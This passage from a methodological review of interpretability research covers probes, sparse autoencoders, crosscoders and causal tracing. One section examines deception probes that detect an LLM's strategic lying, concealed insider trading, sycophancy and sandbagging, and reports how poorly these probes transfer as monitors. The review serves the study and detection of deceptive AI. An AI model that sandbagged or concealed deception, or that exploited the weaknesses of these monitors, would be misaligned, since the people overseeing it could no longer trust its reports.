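5. Decision threshold. To flag individual responses, someone has to decide how high a score is too high.

Bajwa and Poesio found that the best pooling rule depended on the behavior. On a new dataset of conversations with high or low stakes, averaging over tokens gave an AUROC of 0.774, and the last token gave at most 0.687. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the last token did best, at 0.879, and averaging did worst. The sycophantic and honest replies in this dataset share a template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging dilutes the difference, and the best token position depended partly on how the replies were written.

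Regularization can determine whether a finding appears. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that training a model to be a chat assistant moves its representation of sycophantic lying away from its representation of other falsehoods. They disclose in an appendix that, in two Qwen models, this effect appeared only with a regularization strength of 1, not with the 10⁻⁴ they had selected for their main experiments.

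The AUROC doesn't reflect the fifth choice, the threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose honest responses score between −2 and 0 in training and deceptive ones between 1 and 3, so the researcher sets the threshold at 0.5. If every score on a new dataset is 3 points higher, the AUROC is still 1, but the probe flags every honest response as deceptive.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

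Circular analysis means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also calls it "double dipping". In probing, it happens when a researcher picks the layer with the highest test accuracy and reports that accuracy as the result.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any information about the property, and the test set has 200 items, half of each class. Each probe is guessing, so its true accuracy is 0.5 and its measured accuracy has a standard error of

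$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}}\approx 0.035$$

If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 32 accuracies would average about 0.57, which is 2.07 standard errors above the true value. A single probe needs an accuracy of about 0.558 to be significant at the 5% level (one-sided). The chance that at least one of the 32 reaches that level would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Trying three pooling rules and two probe types at each layer gives 192 combinations, and the highest accuracy among them would average about 0.60.

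In a real model, neighboring layers have similar residual streams, so their probes tend to make mistakes on the same items, and 32 similar probes offer fewer chances for a lucky score than 32 independent ones. If every pair of layers had a correlation of ρ, the inflation would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best layer's score would average 0.53, and with ρ = 1 there would be no inflation. Even so, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that an uncorrected search over layers and directions found "significant" correlations with sentiment in a BERT with random weights.

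The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of items and measure its accuracy on another. In the example, the chosen layer would then average 0.50. When data are scarce, researchers can use nested cross-validation:

1. Set aside a fifth of the items.
2. Choose the layer and every other setting by cross-validation on the remaining four fifths.
3. Train the chosen probe on those four fifths and test it on the fifth set aside.
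4. Repeat for the other fifths and average the results.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on simulated gene data with no difference between the two classes. When they tuned a support vector machine by ordinary cross-validation, the best settings had a cross-validation error below 30% in 38% of datasets, although the tuned classifiers did no better than chance on new data. Nested cross-validation removed nearly all of the bias.

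Nested splits correct the accuracy estimate, but they do not make the choice of layer reliable. If layer 14 has a true accuracy of 0.80 and layer 13 has 0.79, then with 200 items and independent errors, layer 13 will score higher about 40% of the time. Reporting which layer each fold selected would show readers how uncertain the location is.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task itself, with little contribution from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this with a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can only get these labels right by recognizing words and memorizing which label each has. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

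They tested this on ELMo, an older language model with two layers that take context into account, using part-of-speech tagging as the real task.

| Probe | Layer | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network | 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

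Part-of-speech probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on recognizing the word itself, which is easier there because the layer is closer to the input. A researcher who asks which layer represents parts of speech can therefore get either answer, depending on the measure. Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective for every probe and both of their tasks, but on the second task, finding the word that each word depends on, their simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

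Selectivity also depends on the probe's settings. Shrinking the neural network probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on layer 1 from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

Other researchers dispute the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best control probe only memorizes and the task looks nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning probes for selectivity by measuring how many bits it takes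 to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, since a probe that has to memorize needs more bits.

A more useful control tests for the shortcut a particular probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

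### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property it detects. A layer might encode the subject's grammatical number because an earlier layer used it, even if nothing downstream does.

Causal probing tests whether a model uses a property by changing that property in the activations and checking whether the output changes. In a sentence like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", a researcher might change the subject's number from singular to plural at one layer and see whether the model switches from "opens" to "open". The result is informative only if the intervention changed the property as intended and left everything else unchanged.

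Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both conditions with separately trained validation probes. Completeness is

$$C=1-\delta(\hat P_Z,P_Z^*)$$

where P̂_Z is what the validation probe reads for the target property after the intervention, P*_Z is what it should read, and δ is the distance between the two distributions, from 0 to 1. Selectivity here means how little the reading of *other* properties changes, such as the number of "keys". (This differs from Hewitt and Liang's use of the word.) It is also scaled from 0 to 1, and an intervention that does nothing scores a perfect 1. To penalize such cases, Canby and colleagues combine the two into a reliability score, 2CS/(C + S).

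These are some of their results for the last layer of BERT, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Stronger interventions change the target more thoroughly but also damage other properties more. INLP's poor completeness may partly come from the test, since every English noun has a grammatical number and the validation probes were not trained on activations like the ones INLP produces.

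The most reliable methods also changed with depth, from nonlinear methods in layers 1 to 9 of BERT to AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. This is a serious problem when comparing layers with a single method. If AlterRep has a large effect in layer 11 and a small one in layer 5, the model may use the property more in layer 11, or AlterRep may work better there. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same criteria to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and reports a new method with perfect completeness and higher reliability than the older ones in most of its tests. Comparing layers would still require knowing the method's reliability at each one.

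Directions that predict well can have little or no useful effect on behavior. Ying and colleagues extracted directions from Llama-3.1-8B that separated true from false in every domain they tested, and others that worked in only one domain. They then steered the model along each direction at layer 15 while it answered factual questions. The single-domain directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, equivalent to changing the odds by 5% to 7%.

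### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known deception probe in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simple true facts as its own responses, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained logistic regression to tell the two cases apart. The response text was the same in both cases, and they left out its last few tokens, so the probe could not learn from whether the statement turned out to be true.

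They compared trained probes across layers and used layer 22 of 80. They scored each response by averaging the probe's scores over the response's tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, and at that threshold it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones. Its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on evaluations (sandbagging). Later papers disagree about the original regularization value, which Bajwa and Poesio give as 10 and Ying and colleagues list as 1.

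Several groups have since tested similar probes on new data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied the original pair of instructions to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets, including some from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

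| Study | Training contrast | New dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio | Honest or deceptive instructions | AI Liar | 0.992 (best of five probes) |
| | | Role-playing | 0.706 (best of five probes) |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-playing | Insider trading, confirming a lie | 0.874 |
| | | Insider trading, first report | 0.706 |
| | | Sandbagging | 0.606 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Honest or deceptive instructions | Convincing Game | 0.984 |
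| | | Sandbagging | 0.518 |
| | | MASK, known facts | 0.374 |
| Ying and colleagues | True or false statements | Sycophantic lying | about 0.55 |

Model size could explain part of the decline. On the role-playing data, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on a 70-billion-parameter model, while Bajwa and Poesio got 0.706 on one with 8 billion. But Ying and colleagues used the same 70-billion-parameter model as the original study, and the probe failed on sycophantic lying. Its AUROC of 0.374 was worse than guessing, because it usually scored honest answers higher than lies.

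The information was present in nearly all of these cases. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on each test dataset directly, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Yoo and Skapars got 0.87 to 0.95 the same way. Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe only on role-playing, at the same layer, and found that restricting it to 14 or 15 selected directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the first insider trading test and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. They chose the directions using labeled examples from the new datasets, so this shows that a transferable direction exists, not that someone could have found it in advance.

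Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings and measured how much of the variance in AUROC each setting explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The layer's share is small partly because of which layers Natarajan and colleagues tried. On Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, and including the first few would probably have raised the share. The share for instructions is still strikingly large. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but the result is equally consistent with probes that detect traces of the instruction's wording. The original pair also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

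They then took the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset, which raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. This figure is circular, and they acknowledge this by calling it a post-hoc ceiling. To check how much of the gain was luck, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so a large part of the gain is real.

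The chosen layer is less consistent than the success of the probes would suggest.

| Study | Model | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 80 | 28% |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 33 of 80 | 41% |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% |

Yoo and Skapars took their layer from Ying and colleagues' analysis, so the last row isn't independent. Ying and colleagues sampled every fifth layer of the larger model and chose the one whose probes transferred best among five kinds of true and false statements, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on instructions. The best layer varied less when the procedure was held fixed. In every model family Ying and colleagues tested, it was the same before and after chat training. But transfer between sycophantic lying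 and other falsehoods peaked twice in most models, once in the middle layers and once near the end.

### Monitoring and localization

The choice of layer matters little when a probe is used only to monitor a model for lying, because the probe only has to predict well. If probes at layers 12 and 20 catch the same lies, choosing between them is an engineering decision, like setting the learning rate, and there is no "true" layer to get wrong. Critics therefore cannot refute a good monitor by finding another layer that works. The monitor's users still need evidence that it works on the kind of deception they expect, at the threshold they will use, and the transfer results above are a problem for them whichever layer they pick.

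A claim about a layer is a localization claim if equal performance at other layers would make it false. "The model represents deception at layer 12" is such a claim if it is meant to distinguish layer 12 from the rest, whereas "a probe at layer 12 detects deception" would still be true if other layers did equally well. Advice to intervene at layer 12 because the probe works best there is also a causal localization claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind such claims: that the representation is concentrated in the chosen place, that the intervention removes all of it, and that the change in behavior reflects the concept being tested.

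Bajwa and Poesio's results show why the advice is risky. They looked for the five neighboring layers where adding the probe's direction most changed the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about whether a behavior was present.

| Behavior | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviors, intervening at the best detection layer would have been at least nine layers too late. Steering also rarely changed what the model wrote, even when it changed the model's yes-or-no answer. For sycophancy, at one steering strength, the difference-of-means direction made the model's replies much more sycophantic but moved its yes-or-no judgment the other way.

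They also suggest that models represent more complex behaviors in later layers, since detection peaked at layer 12 for deception and at layers 19 and 20 for the other two. This is a localization claim, because it compares layers, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one model and three datasets, and the deception dataset differs from the others in more than complexity. Its two classes follow opposite instructions, which may be easy to tell apart in early layers. The deception probe also still scored 0.996 or higher at layers 19 and 20, so the peak at layer 12 is weak evidence of where that representation ends.

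## Sparsity penalties and dictionary size in sparse autoencoders

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are learned in a separate training run, unlike layers, heads and neurons, which are parts of the model itself. A researcher who locates a behavior in an SAE feature therefore depends on choices about how to train the SAE. Many researchers download public SAEs, so someone else has often made those choices.

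### The objective

From an activation x, an SAE computes the feature activations h and the reconstruction x̂:

$$h=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}h+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to x̂. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, λS(h). S is usually either the sum of the activations (L1) or the number of active features (L0). L1 is easier to train with, but it penalizes strong activations more and so shrinks them.

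TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty because they keep only the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. Researchers describe any SAE's sparsity by its L0, the average number of active features per input.

### Two concepts, merged or split

Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. Of ten inputs, eight are blue squares, one is only blue and one is only square. The sparsity penalty adds λ to the loss for each active feature. A "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, reconstructs a blue square exactly but leaves a squared error of 0.5 on the input that is only square.

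| Dictionary | Total squared error | Total active features | Loss at λ = 0.05 | Loss at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue", "square" | 0 | 18 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| "blue", "blue square" | 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| "blue", "square", "blue square" | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Of the two small dictionaries, the one that keeps the concepts separate has the lower loss when the sparsity penalty λ is below 0.0625, and the one that merges them has the lower loss above that value. If the dictionary has room for a third feature, adding the combined feature lowers the loss at any penalty above zero.

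Fixing the number of active features, k, has the same effect. At k = 2, the first dictionary has no error and the second has an error of 0.5. At k = 1, the second dictionary's error is still 0.5, but the first's rises to 8 because it can reconstruct only half of each blue square.

In the last two dictionaries, the "blue" feature activates on only one of the nine blue inputs. Someone who ablated it might conclude that the model hardly uses color.

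### The wrong number of active features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested SAEs with different L0s on artificial activations built from known concepts. Their larger experiment used 50 concepts, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. At an L0 of 18, the SAE still found many of the right features, but at an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture of correlated concepts.

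When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the correct dictionary to an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, which had learned mixtures of the true features. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, so at low L0 they would reject the correct dictionary.

Even a small mismatch in L0 distorted the features. In a smaller experiment with five concepts and a true L0 of 2, they started training from the correct solution but set the L0 to 1.8. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four, and the features for those four each picked up a component of it. When they made the correlation negative, the features picked up a negative component instead.

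Nobody knows whether a language model has a true L0, or what it would be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of feature directions, which rises when many features contain pieces of the same concepts. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the proxy rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and performance on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks peaked at around the same L0. Many SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public SAEs, have an L0 below 100.

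They acknowledge that the proxy sometimes has a broad minimum, so it is better at ruling out bad values than at picking the best one. At an L0 of 750, they also saw signs that the setting was too high for some features and too low for others, which would mean that no single L0 is right for the whole dictionary.

### Feature absorption

The silent "blue" feature has a counterpart in real SAEs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track a word's first letter in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One feature in layer 3 appeared to mean "starts with S". It detected these words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses), but it didn't fire on "short".

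A feature for the word "short" fired instead. It pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature before ablating it, the damage disappeared. This is convincing evidence that the "short" feature had absorbed the letter information.

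The cause is the same as in the toy example. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE uses one fewer active feature by storing both facts in a single feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their absorption rate depends on cut-offs they chose by inspecting the data, but it is probably an underestimate, because they counted only cases where the main feature did not activate at all and a single other feature dominated.

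Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrower ones. In one SAE, "starts with L" split into a feature for capital L and one for lowercase l, and a researcher can find both and add them up. Absorption is harder to notice because the main feature's strongest examples all look right.

The best L0 for this task was well below 200. The first-letter features were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. The SAEs and tests differ from those in *Sparse but Wrong*, but the model is the same, so "the correct L0" seems to depend partly on what a researcher wants the features to do.

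### Dictionary size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether a large enough dictionary would contain a complete list of basic features. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE lacked some of the information that feature carries. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

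Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, or 43%, were missing from the smallest. Lin and Liu describe this share as about a third. Adding the missing features reduced the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3.

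The percentage of missing features depends on the cut-off. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 because features below it tended to improve the reconstruction, and used 0.4 for Gemma for the same reason. This is sensible, but it means the percentages for the two models are not directly comparable.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features in large dictionaries can be broken down further, by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and rebuilt each of 49,152 directions from about four of them. A feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting with E. GPT-4o-mini matched such lists of parts to the correct feature, out of five options, 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

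The parts are clearly related to the whole, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may include something the parts don't capture. The meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity, and changing either could produce a different list of parts.

### Seeds, data and layers

Two SAEs trained with identical settings can still differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then matched features between the SAEs in each pair to maximize total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

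For an SAE with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, an average of about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations.

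The overlap between SAEs' features fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Leask and colleagues, who used small SAEs with a sparsity penalty, found that 94% of features had a close counterpart in another SAE of the same size.

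Features can be consistent across seeds and still be wrong. Agreement between seeds was higher with fewer active features, but *Sparse but Wrong* found that having too few active features produces mixtures of features. Correlations in the data determine those mixtures, so training with different seeds could well produce the same ones.

A shared seed can also make SAEs appear to agree. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped an earlier study match features between neighboring layers. Each SAE learns the activations of one layer, so showing that a feature persists across layers requires comparing different SAEs, and these should have independent seeds.

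The amount of training data matters more for the features than for the reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, all for Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was modestly worse, but just 2% of the features closely matched the reference. With 50 million, 29% did. That may be close to the most one could expect, since even two fully trained SAEs had little in common in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

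Part of the disagreement between seeds may be superficial. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a test with 100 known concepts, 80 with independent directions and 20 with directions lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features for the other 20 reappeared under another seed only about a quarter of the time, because each seed led to different directions within the same plane.

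The directions are non-identifiable because different sets of them fit the data equally well. Only claims about the plane, not about individual features in it, would hold if the seed changed.

### Features that looked unique to a chat model

The clearest case of a penalty producing a false localization claim comes from research on fine-tuning. Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. To find out what this training changes, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024, an SAE that takes the activations of both models as input at once. Each feature j has a single activation f_j but two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activations and one for the chat model's.

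If a feature's base direction has a length near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. The usual measure is

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

which is 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 if the base direction has vanished. Researchers call features above 0.9 "chat-only", and the natural reading is that fine-tuning created them.

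Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can create chat-only features by itself. The penalty for each feature is its activation times the sum of the two lengths,

$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

and this leads to two errors.

The first is complete shrinkage. In a simplified version with squared error and a penalty weight of 0.4, the penalty reduces every contribution by 0.2, stopping at zero. A concept that contributes 1.0 to the chat model and 0.15 to the base model ends up with contributions of 0.8 and 0. It then appears chat-only in the crosscoder, although the base model has it too.

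The second is latent decoupling. Suppose a concept is equally active in both models. One shared feature with an activation of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a sparsity penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, have a total penalty of 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0) = 2. The reconstruction is also the same, so training does not favor the shared feature, and the separate pair would look like one concept that fine-tuning removed and another that it added.

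To see how often this happened, Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, which produced 3,176 chat-only features. For each feature, they calculated the multiple of its chat direction that best helped reconstruct the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They calculated this ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, to detect decoupling, and for its reconstruction error, to detect shrinkage.

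Most of the 3,176 features failed, so the conclusion that fine-tuning had created a new concept was false for those features. Minder and colleagues found similar effects in L1 crosscoders that other researchers had trained.

They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 of 100, and most of its chat-only features passed. Because the sparsity level was the same, the improvement came from how the crosscoder enforced sparsity. The result held for every cut-off they tried on the two ratios.

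An intervention by Minder and colleagues supported the diagnosis. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the features with the highest Δ_norm closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they scored, while the lower half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half. When they ranked the L1 features by the two ratios instead, the upper half did almost as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

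BatchTopK is biased in the other direction, toward shared features. It selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-specific one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, so it could miss some real differences. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this bias, but it found more false chat-only features and no more real ones. Neither type of crosscoder can distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

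### Choosing features for a behavior

Once an SAE is trained, a researcher who wants to locate a behavior such as deception has to choose among thousands of features. One method scores each feature using a contrast set of prompts that show the behavior and prompts that don't. The simplest score is the difference in the feature's average activation between the two groups. Leask and colleagues multiplied this difference by how closely the feature's direction aligns with a trained probe.

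The two scores can rank features differently. If feature A is 2.0 more active on deceptive prompts but has an alignment of 0.1, and feature B is 0.5 more active with an alignment of 0.6, then A ranks higher by the difference in activation, but B ranks higher by the product of that difference and alignment (0.3 against 0.2).

The activation cut-off also affects what a feature appears to represent. One of Minder and colleagues' features had a maximum activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" It looks like a feature for questions about the model itself if the cut-off is 20, but like one for questions about fear or emotion in general if the cut-off is 10.

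Many researchers instead search for features by their automatic labels. A language model reads the text on which a feature is most active and writes a description, and a second model scores the description by using it to predict where the feature fires. In a common version of this scoring, the second model sees passages with some words marked and decides whether those words fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested whether a good score requires the description.

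In Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 small, passages where the feature was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, and passages where it was active had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over the two kinds of passage). The language models were right 83.8% of the time. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, a rule without that extra information was still more accurate than the language models, at 90.2% compared with 84.4%. A comparison on a small set of Gemma features was inconclusive.

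Chen does not show that the language models used this shortcut or that published rankings of features are wrong. On ordinary text without the shortcuts, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when given the right description, and 0.013 when given another feature's description. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but the scores overstate the evidence for them. Chen also cites work in which SAEs trained on random networks scored close to ordinary SAEs.

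Even a feature with an accurate label may track the words that usually come with a behavior rather than the behavior itself. If every deceptive prompt in a contrast set contains the word "lie", a feature for that word will rank near the top. The results of Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes depended mostly on the choice of instructions, which suggests that this risk is serious.

A proper test would include deceptive prompts without the usual words and honest prompts with them. The two questions about being scared are a small test of this kind, and they show that the feature responds to more than the word "scared", though it might still be responding to "you".

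In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring how many examples of a concept the feature activates on and using interventions to test whether absorption explains the examples it misses.

### Usefulness, ensembles and interventions

Many SAE researchers accept that dictionaries vary but don't think this makes them useless. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses. Ghosh and colleagues' results support this view. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were about as good as the reference at concentrating a known concept in a single feature, even though almost none of their features matched.

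This is a good argument for using SAEs to monitor or steer a model, but it doesn't support a claim that a behavior depends on one particular feature if an SAE trained with another seed or dictionary size would have divided the same activations differently.

Researchers can also train several SAEs with different seeds and combine them. The combined dictionary covers concepts that a single run would miss, and features that recur are less likely to be artifacts of one seed. But an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. Ten crosscoders with the same L1 penalty would probably all report false chat-only features. L1 SAEs were also the more reproducible kind in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, so agreement between seeds would have given researchers misplaced confidence. It would be safer to vary the penalty type and the L0 as well as the seed.

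The strongest reply is that interventions can validate a feature however it was found. If adding a direction to the activations reliably changes the behavior in the expected way, the direction matters, even if another SAE would not have found it. Past results support this reply, since interventions exposed both the absorbed letter information and the false chat-only features.

Such a test shows that a direction affects the behavior, but not that it is the only or best description of where the behavior happens. Minder and colleagues also patched the chat model's activations into the base model only at template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. This closed the gap between the models at least as well as the more chat-specific half of the features did. The two results are compatible, since 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on those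 tokens. Still, the intervention supports locating the chat behavior either in more than a thousand features or in a handful of token positions.

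## Layer ranges in knowledge editing and unlearning

To edit a fact in a model, researchers rewrite weights in the layers they think hold it. A successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact is located there if the same edit would have worked just as well in other layers.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. It is a form of activation patching with three runs:

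1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and run the model again.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token position, in one layer or a window of layers.

The effect of a location is the probability of the right answer o in the third run minus its probability in the second:

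$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{noisy, restored}}(o)-P_{\text{noisy}}(o)$$

For 1,000 facts the model knew, it gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noisy run. Restoring ten MLP layers around layer 17, at the last token of the subject, raised the probability to 15.0%, recovering about 35% of the loss. Restoring attention layers at the same token recovered at most 1.6 percentage points. Meng and colleagues' claim that middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the subject's last token rests mainly on these figures.

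### Choices that move the peak

The noise must be strong enough to lower the probability of the right answer, or there is little to restore. Meng and colleagues used noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and found that a third of that barely lowered the probability. Other noise distributions gave smaller but still usable effects. Swapping in a different subject instead of adding noise changed the results more, making the peak barely visible in Zhang and Nanda's tests.

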